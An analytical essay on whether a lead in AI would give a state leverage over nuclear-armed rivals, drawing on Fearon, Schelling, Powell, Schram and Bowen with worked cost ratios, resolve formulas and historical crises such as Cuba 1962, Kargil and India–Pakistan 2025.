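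Even the figure of 150 million tonnes of soot is largely a convention. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for a full-scale war from 20 to 290 million tonnes. In its simulations of smaller amounts, doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes more than tripled the cooling six to fifteen years later, because a denser cloud lifts more of its soot above the height where rain can remove it.

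### Ratios for a rule, a territory and a regime

Comparing deaths with a stake requires a common unit. One option is to measure a stake by the most deaths a government would accept among its own people to win all of it. A government might accept 1,000 deaths to win a dispute over a trade or technology rule and 100,000 to win a disputed territory. For its own survival it might accept 30 million, slightly more than the Soviet Union lost in the Second World War. These values are only illustrative, but they differ so much that moderate errors in them change little.

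The table uses a rough figure of 100,000 direct deaths per warhead and leaves out famine. Xia and colleagues' estimates work out at about 270,000 direct deaths per weapon in the war between India and Pakistan and about 82,000 in the largest war, where many weapons would presumably hit smaller targets. The table's columns show one warhead reaching a city, then roughly half of North Korea's warheads, half of China's, and half of Russia's deployed long-range warheads. The columns overstate how many would reach the United States, since some of these weapons lack the range and others would fail or be in storage. Each entry is c, the cost of war divided by the value of the stake.

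| Stake (deaths the government would accept) | 1 warhead | 30 warheads | 310 warheads | 900 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade or technology rule (1,000) | 100 | 3,000 | 31,000 | 90,000 |
| Disputed territory (100,000) | 1 | 30 | 310 | 900 |
| The government's own survival (30 million) | 0.003 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

If A already holds half the stake, then under Powell's rule it can credibly threaten war only while c_A is below 0.5. For the trade rule, that limit is 500 expected deaths, so A would refuse to fight over it if there were even a 1% chance of one warhead reaching a city, even if A were certain to win. For the territory, the limit is 50,000 expected deaths, equivalent to a 50% chance of losing one city's worth of people.

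These ratios assume that the war turns nuclear. If A thought there was only a 1% chance of that, every entry would be a hundredth as large. The trade rule would still not be worth a war in any column. The territory's ratio would be 0.3 against North Korea, low enough for a credible threat if A were 95% likely to win and conventional losses were small. It would still be about 3 against China and about 9 against Russia. AI superiority could therefore help A in a territorial dispute with a small nuclear power, but it would not give A a credible threat of war against a large one.

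The bottom row applies only to a government whose own survival is at stake. If A wants to remove B's government, B's stake belongs in that row, but A's stake may be worth no more than a territory. The same limit then applies to A's threat, and B has far more reason to resist.

B's alternative to fighting is to lose everything, so it prefers war if its chance of winning, 1 − p, exceeds c_B. If A were 95% likely to win, a government in B that valued its survival at 30 million lives would fight only if it expected fewer than 1.5 million deaths. Many rulers would not make this calculation on their people's behalf. Fearon noted that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he left such cases out of his model. For a ruler who expects to be killed after surrendering, c_B may be close to 0 however many others die. That would remove the limit on what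 B would risk, and the same would be true of A if its own government were in danger.

### When AI raises the stakes

B might see what looks like a trade dispute over chips or computing power as a struggle for survival if it believes that accepting A's terms would leave it permanently subordinate. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, cites leading technologists who warned in July that they could be close to automating AI research. A government that expected AI to speed up AI development might well conclude that it could never recover a lost lead.

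Permanence alone doesn't raise the stakes very much. A benefit that lasts forever is worth about three times as much as the same benefit for ten years at a discount rate of 4% a year, and about eleven times as much at 1%. Dividing 3,000 by eleven still leaves a ratio above 270. Breadth raises the stakes more, because a subordinate state might also lose every later dispute, including one over who governs it. That would move the stake from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

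If the stakes rose this far for both sides, a war in which each lost 3 million people would cost each side 0.1 of the stake instead of 3,000 times the stake. A could then credibly threaten war if it held half the stake and had a 95% chance of winning. B would also go to war at even odds rather than let A have more than 0.6 of the stake, whereas at the original cost it would have preferred any settlement to war. At those odds, the range of peaceful settlements would shrink from the whole stake to a share for A of between 0.4 and 0.6, leaving much less room for either side to misjudge the other. Each side's chance of winning would again affect the bargaining, as it does in a low-cost conventional war.

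Russia's larger arsenal would prevent most of this. With 900 warheads reaching A's cities, c_A would still be 3 in a dispute that A valued as highly as its own survival. The stakes also might not rise equally for both sides. If B feared subordination but A could live comfortably without winning, c_B would fall but c_A would not, so B would resist harder and A's threat would be no more credible than before.

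### Costs that remain after a successful disarming strike

Even if A destroyed all of B's nuclear weapons before B could launch any, smoke from A's attack could damage A's own harvests. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this argument against first strikes in the 1980s, and Ross reports that climate scientists now call the problem "self-assured destruction".

A small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia could cool the United States even if no warhead landed there. In a simulation described in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, the United States cooled by about 4°C in the first year, and the disruption lasted about six years.

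Even a small fraction of the predicted American famine deaths would reach the most A would accept for the disputed territory, which is about 50,000 deaths. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its proportional share of the 255 million famine deaths in the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled would be about 10 million. It would probably lose far fewer because it grows a large food surplus, but 50,000 is only half of one per cent of that share. Some other effects are much smaller. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts the extra skin cancer deaths from a war of the same size at under 10,000 worldwide in the first 10 to 15 years.

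How much of this cost A would face depends on what it attacked. The famine studies assume that cities and industrial areas burn, whereas a disarming strike would target silos, submarines and mobile launchers, many of them far from large cities. Conventional weapons or sabotage might produce hardly any soot. A would still suffer military losses and the economic damage from attacking a major power. The National Academies committee warned that even a local nuclear shock could spread through supply chains and financial systems. Disarming B can therefore greatly reduce c_A but not eliminate it, and the remaining cost could still be too high to justify fighting over a minor stake.

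But a cost that A's leaders ignore will not restrain them. Robock and colleagues report that the US Defense Department's models cover blast and some fallout but not climate or famine. They also describe an argument among nuclear strategists that emphasizing these effects could weaken deterrence, because adversaries might think the United States would hold back to protect the climate. In bargaining terms, those strategists worry that B would raise its estimate of c_A.

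### Leaders who do not weigh losses in proportion

All these ratios are based on the assumption that losing ten cities is ten times as bad as losing one. Some leaders may instead care less about each further loss, or give little weight to losses that fall on other people. A leader who gave their country's losses a hundredth of their full weight would face the same ratios as one who counted them fully but saw a 1% chance of nuclear war. Such a leader would still not fight over a trade rule, but might threaten a small nuclear power over territory.

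Others might regard a single nuclear explosion on one of their cities as unacceptable. The differences between the table's columns would then no longer matter, and North Korea's 60 warheads could deter A about as well as Russia's thousands. But states do accept some risk of a nuclear hit in pursuit of their goals, which they would never do if they considered a hit literally unacceptable. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both governments took steps to avoid escalation, as Kristensen and Korda describe.

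A more realistic version assumes that any nuclear hit causes A the same very large but finite loss. A would then fight only if it were very unlikely to be hit at all. Cutting the number of arriving warheads from 900 to 9 would gain A nothing, because a single warhead would cause the same loss. But leaders who cared only about hits on their own soil would also ignore the war's effects on the climate, so they would underestimate the harm from a disarming strike that they believed was certain to succeed.

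## Bargaining by risking nuclear war

A government that would never start a nuclear war on purpose might still do things that make one more likely. It can put its forces on alert, send warships to enforce a blockade or fly aircraft close to a rival's borders. Each step adds some chance of a collision, false alarm or panicked order that leads to a war neither side wants. If the rival finds this danger harder to bear than the government does, it may give way. Strategists call this brinkmanship, and it could let A pressure B even though neither can credibly threaten all-out war. Whether a lead in AI would help A depends on what decides these contests.

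### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

A state that says it may retaliate also admits that it may not, and its rival will probably guess that it won't. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) argues that such a threat can still work if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. His example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he instead rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the threat is more convincing, because nobody has to choose to drown.

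In a nuclear crisis, the chance comes from how governments make decisions. They act on incomplete warnings, delegate authority to people who may judge differently, and misread each other's commitments. Schelling therefore compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. A person on the slope can slip despite trying not to, and drag down anyone roped to them.

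Threatening a risk of war is also less dangerous for A if the threat fails. If B defies a threat of certain war, A must either start the war or reveal that it was bluffing, whereas A can carry out a threat of a 5% chance of war and still have a 95% chance of avoiding it.

Schelling distinguished between deterring a rival from acting and compelling it to act. To deter B, A can make a threat and do nothing more unless B acts. If A wants B to give something up, A has to start creating the danger and keep it going until B complies. Schelling imagined a 1% risk of disaster for each week of refusal, which would add up to about 9.6% over ten weeks. The risk has to be low enough for A to bear while B decides. If A can end the danger whenever it likes, B may wait for A to back down.

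B can use the same tactic. Schelling thought that the side in danger of losing a limited war had the most reason to create a shared risk of a larger one. If AI gave A much better conventional forces, B could respond by making any fight between the two more dangerous for both.

### How much risk a state will accept

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) turned Schelling's idea into a model in which a crisis can end in three ways for each state. The state can prevail because its rival backs down, for a payoff of *w*; back down itself, for a payoff of −*a*; or suffer a nuclear strike because events get out of control, for a payoff of −*n*. Its resolve, *R*, is the largest risk of a strike that it would run to prevail.

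Suppose A knew that B would give way once the risk reached r. Holding on until then would be worth (1 − r)w − rn to A, and backing down immediately would be worth −a. A therefore holds on if

(1 − r)w − rn ≥ −a.

Solving for the largest r that satisfies this condition gives

R = (w + a)/(w + n).

If the payoffs are 1 for winning, −1 for backing down and −20 for a strike, R is 2/21, or about 9.5%. A state with this resolve could put up with Schelling's 1% weekly risk for just under ten weeks if it were sure that its rival would then give in.

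The formula also works with the cost ratios calculated earlier. Let c be how much worse a strike is than backing down, measured in multiples of the difference between winning and losing. Then R = 1/(1 + c). Suppose A wants to remove B's government but values this only as much as a disputed territory, and 310 of B's warheads could reach A's cities. A's c is 310 on the earlier figures, so it would accept a risk of about 0.3%. If B's government is fighting for its survival against 900 of A's warheads, its c is 3 and it would accept a risk of 25%. B would be almost 80 times as resolute as A despite facing about three times as many warheads.

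#### Why the odds of winning a war drop out

The formula does not include p, A's probability of winning a war, because none of the crisis's three endings is a war that A could win. A backs down, B backs down, or both suffer a catastrophe. Under Nash's rule, p could affect the terms when war might start by accident, but only because the winner would still collect the stake.

Even if the winner of a nuclear war collected the stake, p would hardly affect resolve. In the example above, winning is worth 2 more than losing, so raising A's chance of winning from 50% to 95% would reduce A's loss from the disaster by 0.9. If n was 20 at 50%, it would fall to 19.1, and A's resolve would rise from 9.5% to just under 10%.

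This result depends on what the model leaves out. In a later paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell observed that standard accounts of brinkmanship give the military balance almost no role "largely by assumption". *Threading the Needle* (2025) and *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* likewise study conventional operations that both put military pressure on a rival and raise the nuclear risk.

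#### Why a clear difference in resolve prevents a crisis

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The state willing to accept more risk wins, but both states risk a nuclear strike until the loser quits. This differs from an ordinary auction, in which losing bidders pay nothing.

A state that knows it will lose should therefore never bid. If A's resolve is 9.5% and B's is 25%, B can always hold out past the point where A must quit, so A does better to concede at the start than to run some risk and concede later. This holds even if neither side knows the other's exact resolve, as long as both know whose is higher. In Powell's model, crises happen only when this is unclear and each side thinks the other might back down first.

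Uncertainty also makes states stop well short of their limits. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. His formulas imply that a state whose own resolve is 10% would quit once the risk reached about 2.5%. Because its rival often quits sooner, the average risk it runs is about 1.5%. The state would accept a 10% risk for certain victory, but holding on a little longer only slightly raises the chance that the other side gives in.

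Each side's resolve matters, and so does what its rival believes about that resolve. A state with a reputation for toughness can press harder because its rival expects to lose and quits earlier. The danger of nuclear war is greatest when the two sides seem evenly matched.

### Missile defence and the willingness to take risks

Powell developed this model to study missile defence. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national system. Its supporters argued that without it, small nuclear states could deter the United States from intervening in their regions. Powell asked how much freedom of action the system would restore and how it would change the risk of a nuclear attack.

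Powell first considered a crisis without defences. A small nuclear state's government would almost always be more resolute than the United States in a crisis over whether that government would be overthrown, so the United States would generally stay out. Over lesser issues, it could be unclear which side was more resolute. Powell defined a "rogue" state as one willing to run unusually high risks. The more strongly the United States believed it faced such a state, the less likely it was to intervene, and the more likely the other state was to resist if the United States did intervene.

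Missile defences don't stop the rival from launching, but they reduce the expected damage. If they stop a share e of strikes, the expected cost of an attack falls from n to (1 − e)n, and the defended state behaves as if its resolve were

R(e) = (w + a)/[w + (1 − e)n].

If w and a are 1 and n is 20, stopping half of all strikes raises resolve from 9.5% to 18%, and stopping 90% raises it to 67%. Dividing the original resolve by 1 − e, the share of strikes that get through, would give 95% in the second case. That overstates the effect because the state also loses its chance of prevailing when a crisis gets out of control, and defences do not restore that chance.

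If A stops 95% of strikes, the expected damage falls to 1, the same as the cost of backing down, and A's resolve reaches 100%. A would then accept even a certain attack rather than concede, so it would no longer need to leave anything to chance. When more is at risk, A must stop a much larger share of strikes to reach this point. If n were 1,000, stopping 95% would raise resolve only from 0.2% to 3.9%, and A would need to stop 99.9% to reach 100%.

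Powell found that defences made the United States more likely to intervene and its opponent, a small state, less likely to resist, but both effects were very small unless the defences were very good. With moderate defences, the small state is still clearly more resolute, so neither side has much reason to behave differently.

He also found that better defences could make a nuclear attack more likely. As defences improve, the United States presses harder, and it becomes less clear which side will give way. The probability of attack keeps rising until the defences are very effective, then falls as the United States becomes clearly more resolute. It drops below its original level only if the defences are almost flawless. This holds even if no one overestimates how well the defences work.

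The table illustrates the trade-off using the beliefs behind Powell's missile defence results. B thinks there is an even chance that A's resolve without defences is 10% or less, and A is 90% confident that B's resolve is at least 10%. The figures come from solving only the bidding stage of his model. They leave out the cost of conventional fighting and the chance to stay out or back down before bidding begins, so they differ from his published results.

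| Share of strikes stopped | A prevails | B attacks with nuclear weapons | A strike gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 9% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 15% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 45% | 35% | 0.4% |

Defences that stop 80% of strikes raise A's chance of prevailing from 2% to 9%, but they roughly double the chance that a nuclear weapon hits A. The chance of a hit returns to its original level only when defences stop about 97% of strikes, and by then B is more than thirty times as likely to attack. A is still better off on average, because the extra victories matter more to it than the extra risk.

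Real systems would have had difficulty reaching the bottom rows of the table. The reported design requirement was 95% effectiveness against a small attack. Former defence secretary William Perry expected 80–90% on the test range within a few years, and much less in actual use.

### Whether leaders bargain this way

Schelling's argument depends on events slipping out of leaders' control. In a 2023 article, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott object that leaders rarely lose that much control. An accident may kill people or even set off a nuclear weapon, but a nuclear war starts only when somebody decides to respond with another nuclear weapon. Unless a machine retaliates automatically, a leader still has to make the choice that Schelling considered too irrational to threaten.

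They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to intercept it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. A Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event led to war, because both governments chose not to escalate.

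Pauly and McDermott conclude that much of the danger comes from the people making these choices. They describe three sources of risk: accidents, leaders' loss of control over themselves, and their loss of control over others. After an accident, an angry leader may take more risks and be overconfident of winning, while a frightened one may become more cautious. A humiliated leader may want revenge even when it would be ruinous. Leaders also tend to overestimate their own control over events and to see a rival's actions as more deliberate than they are, so they might mistake an accident for an attack. A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would be irrational, because nobody can be sure the other leader will stay rational.

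In Powell's model, the danger builds up by itself while a crisis lasts, and each state only chooses when to quit. If leaders' emotions instead create much of the danger, the same step could be nearly harmless with one leader and catastrophic with another. Pauly and McDermott think crises are less stable than the traditional theory implies. Like Schelling, they assume that neither side can disarm the other.

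*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) collects three replies to the article. Joshua Rovner doubts that these threats give much leverage. Leaders who see their rivals as competent and united won't believe that those rivals are about to lose control. A vague threat may also suggest that the threatener lacks the resolve to make a clear one. Pretending to be mad gives the target no reason to give in, because a mad leader might attack anyway. Rovner finds few successful cases and thinks that fear of nuclear weapons has made leaders consistently cautious. The book chapter *Standoffs* also argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion.

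Marika Landau-Wells points out that a threat depends on what its target believes. If B can't imagine A's leaders losing their tempers, A gains no leverage even if they are prone to it. Janice Gross Stein adds that leaders may not know their own limits until they have to choose. She considers Russia's threats over Ukraine a weak test of Schelling's theory, because in the war's first year Russia made veiled verbal threats but did not put its strategic nuclear forces on alert. The United States ruled out sending its own forces, then gradually supplied more powerful weapons while watching how Russia responded.

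Pauly and McDermott accept that psychology may limit coercion as well as enable it, and say the net effect is unclear. They count about twenty nuclear crises so far, though the number depends on how one counts them. None led to nuclear war, but that doesn't show they were safe. If each had carried a 1.5% risk of nuclear war, as in Powell's example, the chance of getting through all twenty without one would still have been 74%.

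There is some direct evidence that leaders have deliberately used the risk of nuclear war to bargain. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, found that senior officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could start without anyone deliberately choosing it. They accepted some of this risk and deliberately manipulated it to influence the Soviet Union. This supports Schelling's account of how such crises work, though it can't show how often the tactic succeeds.

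### What AI superiority could change

A lead in AI could change what each side stands to gain or lose in such a contest. Suppose both sides start with w and a at 1 and n at 20. If winning would make A's lead permanent, w might rise to 5 for A, raising its resolve from 9.5% to 24%. But if B feared permanent subordination, its cost of backing down, a, might also rise to 5, raising its resolve to 29%. B would then be more resolute than A, even though A had better technology and more to gain. A promise to leave B's government and core interests alone might help A more than extending its lead, if B believed the promise.

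Better intelligence could also help A. If A could use AI analysis of intercepted messages and military movements to learn how much risk B would accept, it could press only where B was likely to give way. Knowing this would not make A willing to run more risk, so it would give A no leverage over issues where B was clearly more resolute. B might also hide its limits or fake higher ones. And if Stein is right that leaders sometimes discover their limits only by making a choice, B may have no settled limit for A to find in advance.

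A could gain more by reducing its exposure to retaliation. Powell's formula applies to any technology that stops a known share of B's strikes, including interceptors that AI helped to design. His warning about partial defences also applies, because an AI lead that let A stop most, but not nearly all, of B's warheads could make A bolder and a nuclear attack more likely.

The formula fits a disarming strike less well. Powell assumes that defences don't change the rival's ability to launch, and therefore don't affect how easily a crisis gets out of control. If B thought A might destroy its weapons on the ground, it could disperse them, give local commanders authority to fire or automate retaliation. Matthew Kroenig argues that states with superior nuclear forces will run greater risks. In Schelling's image of two climbers roped together, a state planning a disarming strike is like a climber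 planning to cut the rope before pushing the other off. Pauly and McDermott reply that the strike may not be effective enough, and that the rival may act first if it sees that the other side has this ability.

AI might also make crises move faster, leaving less time to catch mistakes. According to a result by Barry Nalebuff that Powell cites, this would not change the total risk that rational states run, because they would quit sooner. But they could do so only if they noticed how quickly the danger was growing. Leaders who overestimated their control over automated systems might stay in as long as they would in a slower crisis, and run a much greater risk than they meant to accept.

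## Limited war between nuclear-armed states

A state with AI superiority (A) might never need to threaten nuclear war. It could use better drones, sensors and planning to win a war small enough that neither side used nuclear weapons. If the war stayed conventional, A would lose ships or brigades but not cities, and its chance of winning, p, would again shape the settlement.

How much A could gain this way depends on r, the probability that a conventional war becomes nuclear. The earlier examples treated r as fixed, but r probably depends on how much force A uses, how fast it wins and what it attacks.

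### The stability–instability paradox

In a 1965 essay discussed in *Threading the Needle*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that secure second-strike forces on both sides could make conventional war between them more likely. Each side knows using nuclear weapons would be suicidal, so it may feel safer starting a smaller fight. Theorists call this the stability–instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level produces instability below it.

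The paradox favors whoever wins the local fight. The loser must either accept a limited defeat or escalate, and defeat looks better the more certain it is that escalation would end in ruin. Elbridge Colby, who later became the US undersecretary of defense for policy, worried in 2021 that China could use this logic to seize Taiwan and leave the United States to decide whether reversing the seizure was worth the risk.

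India and Pakistan are the usual example. They fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon, and the Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* uses the paradox to explain much of their rivalry since. In April 2025 an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 27 people. According to the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, the crisis that followed included airstrikes, missile exchanges, drone warfare and cyber operations before a ceasefire on 10 May. The online magazine South Asian Voices reports that nuclear signalling was muted this time, whereas in a 2019 crisis India reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine to deter Pakistan.

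These conflicts show that nuclear-armed states can fight each other on a limited scale. They are weaker evidence that such fighting wins concessions, since Kargil ended with both armies back behind the line where they started. The loser can also prepare for the next conflict. *Lesson from May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, published by the Pakistani research institute CISS, reports that Pakistan set up a command for its conventional missiles in August 2025 and tested one of these missiles, with a range of 400 km, in April 2026.

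Sceptics doubt that anyone can rely on a war staying limited. Robert Jervis pointed out that being able to win a conventional war is different from being able to keep it conventional. Kenneth Waltz thought a state needed only enough troops to act as a tripwire, because fighting beyond that point served no purpose. If they are right, r is too high for A's better odds to matter.

### When more force brings more risk

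In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell adds military strength to brinkmanship by letting the challenger choose how much force to use. More force raises both the challenger's chance of winning, p, and the risk of catastrophe, r.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that r = 0.1p², so that enough force to guarantee victory brings a 10% risk of nuclear war, and that A would lose ten times the value of the stake in a nuclear war. A's value for war is then (1 − r)p − 10r. This is highest when A uses enough force for a 47% chance of winning, which carries a 2.2% risk of nuclear war. If A would instead lose a hundred times the value of the stake, it does best with a token force that has only a 5% chance of winning.

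AI might let A fight with less risk at every level of force. If it halved that risk in the first case, A would do best to use more force, which would raise its chance of winning from 47% to 88% but also raise the risk of nuclear war from 2.2% to 3.9%. Partial missile defences can have the same effect in Powell's earlier model.

The example leaves out B's response. In Powell's full model, B can make a war more dangerous without changing its own chance of winning. *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025) suggests raising the alert level of nuclear forces as the natural real-world equivalent. A's reaction depends on which side is more resolute.

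If both sides know that the defender, B, is more resolute than the challenger, A, then A limits its force. *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (Powell 2012), an earlier lecture on the model, explains that A does this so that B cannot outbid it in a contest of resolve. Suppose A would accept a risk of up to 9.5% and B up to 25%. If A sent a large force, B might be able to push the risk to 15%, and A would have to withdraw. A smaller force gives B less scope to raise the risk but leaves much of A's military advantage unused.

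If both sides know that A is more resolute, A can add force until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. If neither side knows who is more resolute, A may use a lot of force in the hope that B will back down. This was also the dangerous case in Powell's earlier model. Powell also found that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes intense conflict less likely but low-level conflict more likely, which is his formal version of Snyder's paradox.

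### When a one-sided war is safer

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Peter Schram instead assumes that a longer war gives accidents, misread radar signals and overambitious commanders more chances to cause a nuclear war. Wars between unequal forces tend to be short, so overwhelming force might reduce the nuclear risk.

Schram's model has a rate for each way that a war can end. It turns nuclear at a rate n, and one side wins conventionally at a rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets the general speed of conventional victory. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the sides are evenly matched, so even wars take longest to settle. The probability that the war turns nuclear is the nuclear rate divided by the sum of both rates:

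r = n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))).

Suppose n equals α. At even odds, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so a conventional ending is four times as likely as a nuclear one and r is 20%. At p = 0.95, a conventional ending is about 21 times as likely and r falls to about 4.5%. The average war is also less than a quarter as long, which reduces conventional losses.

This can make a large difference to A's bargaining position. If each side would lose ten times the stake in a nuclear war, and conventional losses are ignored, an evenly matched war is worth −1.6 to A. Raising p to 0.95 while r stayed at 20% would improve this only to −1.24. If r also fell to 4.5%, the value would rise to 0.45. A could then credibly threaten war if it held less than 45% of the stake, whereas at even odds it would prefer getting nothing to fighting. Most of A's leverage would come from making the war shorter, which would also reduce B's expected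 losses.

When nuclear war costs hundreds of times the stake, A needs a much larger advantage. The table shows the chance of winning A would need to prefer war. It uses Schram's formula with n at 0.4α, as in one of Schram's examples, and leaves out conventional losses. The last three rows use the earlier cost ratios for a disputed territory if 30, 310 or 900 warheads reached A's cities.

| Cost of nuclear war to A, in multiples of the stake | Chance of winning needed if A would otherwise lose the whole stake | Chance needed if A already holds half |
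|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| 30 | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| 310 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 900 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

A 95% chance of winning would be enough for A to defend a territory against a small nuclear power, but against a large one with 310 warheads, A would need a chance above 99%. No military planner can estimate odds that precisely. The results also depend on n, which nobody has measured. If n were a tenth as large, a chance of about 92% would be enough against 310 warheads.

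Military strength could also make A's promises to its allies more credible. With the values from the same example, a defender needs only a 10% chance of winning to fight in a world without nuclear weapons, but a 50% chance if the war might turn nuclear. A rival could exploit that reluctance, especially in places that neither side values highly. If AI raised A's odds above 50%, its promise to defend such a place would become credible again. Schram finds that nuclear risk can instead let the defender manage with smaller forces where both sides care a great deal, as in Cold War Germany.

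#### Hungary in 1956 and Kashmir in 2019

Schram's model could explain why nuclear-armed states have sometimes acted with overwhelming force when other theories would predict restraint. In 1956 the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and crushed the Hungarian revolution in about eight days. When his son asked why the Americans had not intervened, Nikita Khrushchev replied that "everything happened so quickly that possibly they simply did not have ...". In 2019 India ended the special autonomy of the part of Kashmir it controls and sent in 40,000 to 45,000 extra soldiers and police. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked his critics in parliament whether they wanted him to go to war.

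Both governments may have had other reasons to move fast, as Schram accepts. Neither case became a war between nuclear powers, so they cannot show that a one-sided war is less likely to escalate. They do suggest that local superiority can discourage a nuclear-armed rival from interfering. But the Soviet Union and India were strengthening their control of places they already held, which is easier than taking something from a rival.

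### Fast attacks that raise the nuclear risk

Schram's calculation holds n constant as p rises, but the methods A would use to win in days might raise n. A might open the war by attacking B's radars, communications and command posts. Some of these may also serve B's nuclear forces, and B could mistake the attack for the start of a disarming strike. Schram lists fighting near important nuclear facilities among the things that raise n, along with accident-prone forces, larger arsenals, the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and decentralised or automated launch decisions.

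Moving from even odds to 95% divides p(1 − p) in the formula by about 5.3. If A's methods also made n more than about 5.3 times as high, the short war would be more likely to turn nuclear than the long one.

Schram leaves this possibility to future research. The appendix adds that if more force always meant more risk, as Powell assumes, the model would no longer predict that states sometimes use more force to shorten a war, though its other results would still hold. Powell and Schram therefore disagree about whether more force always means more risk, which is an empirical question that game theory cannot settle, and there is little evidence. Most of the studies of war duration that Schram cites find that unequal opponents fight shorter wars, but at least one does not. Russia did not get a short war in Ukraine despite its much larger forces. No two major nuclear powers have ever fought a long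 conventional war from which n could be estimated.

AI could raise or lower the risk. A could use precise weapons to defeat an isolated force while leaving B's command system alone, which would shorten the war without raising n very much. A could also attack hundreds of targets at once, too fast for B's leaders to work out what A was trying to do. Both methods might give A the same p.

### Whether more resolute states take more risks

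Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, question a different part of the standard theory. In a pure contest of nerves, the state that minds war less takes more risk and does better. But states in a crisis also send weapons to allies, run blockades and carry out airstrikes, and these actions have costs and benefits of their own. Kenkel and Schram note that Western governments armed Ukraine because the weapons helped it fight, not because they hoped Russia would lose its nerve first.

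In one of Kenkel and Schram's examples, a state facing a challenge can respond cautiously, keeping 40% of the stake with a 5% risk of full-scale war, or boldly, keeping 75% with a 20% risk. If war would cost the state twice the stake, the cautious response is worth 0.28 of the stake and the bold one 0.20. If war would cost it only as much as the stake, the values are 0.33 and 0.40. The more resolute state, for which war is less costly, therefore responds boldly. Kenkel and Schram prove that this pattern holds under any bargaining procedure, as long as neither side would start a full-scale war deliberately and the two options cost every type of state the same.

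The pattern can reverse when those costs differ. In a second example, full-scale war has a cost of 0.1 for the more resolute state and 0.3 for the less resolute one. The cautious response has a cost of 0.10 for the more resolute state and 0.45 for the other, while the bold response has costs of 0.40 and 0.50, respectively. The more resolute state now chooses caution because that response has a much lower cost for it. The less resolute state's costs are almost the same for either response, so it chooses the bold one, which keeps more of the stake but carries four times the risk.

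An AI lead could put A in the position of the more resolute state here. If A had cheap cyberattacks or small drones that carried little risk of escalation, it might use them even though it was willing to risk more, and B could mistake this restraint for weakness. The cautious response also brings A a smaller share, so having good low-risk options doesn't mean A will win large concessions.

This reversal is harder to produce when the larger war would be nuclear. The more resolute state's extra cost of acting boldly must exceed the other state's by more than the added risk of war times the difference in their war losses. In the example, the gap in extra costs is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03. If the two states would instead lose ten and twenty times the stake, the threshold would be 0.15 × 10, or 1.5. Differences in the cost of limited action would then matter only between options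 with nearly the same nuclear risk.

### When conventional threats have worked

In *Threading the Needle*, Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College studied real attempts to coerce nuclear-armed states by threatening them with a limited conventional defeat. He argues that such a threat works only if the challenger can win while limiting the area, targets, size of force and duration of the fighting. The challenger must also have a strong second-strike force, so that the target cannot credibly answer a local defeat with nuclear threats.

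To test this, Bowen looked at crises between nuclear powers in which one side backed a demand with a threat of conventional force. Thirteen demands relied at least partly on the prospect of a limited conventional victory. Five succeeded, and in all five the challenger met both conditions. Two others, Russian and American attempts to coerce each other over Ukraine, were still undecided when he wrote.

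Bowen then compared two pairs of crises in detail. In early 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain posts up to 12 km into the Indian side. India retook the most important heights with infantry and aircraft, but forbade its pilots to cross the line. Pakistan could have widened the war but agreed to withdraw in July. Each country had only about eight warheads, and Pakistan had no good way of destroying India's before India could use them.

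India tried again after militants attacked its parliament in December 2001. It mobilised over 500,000 troops for eight months and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects and stop supporting militants in Kashmir. The nuclear balance had not changed and Kashmir still mattered to both sides. But India lacked suitable helicopters for raids on militant camps, and its army would have needed at least four to six weeks to seize even small areas of Pakistan. Pakistan banned two militant groups and promised to curb infiltration, but it did not hand over the suspects and militants kept crossing into Kashmir. This comparison supports Bowen's first condition, because India's larger army was of little use without a quick and limited way to win.

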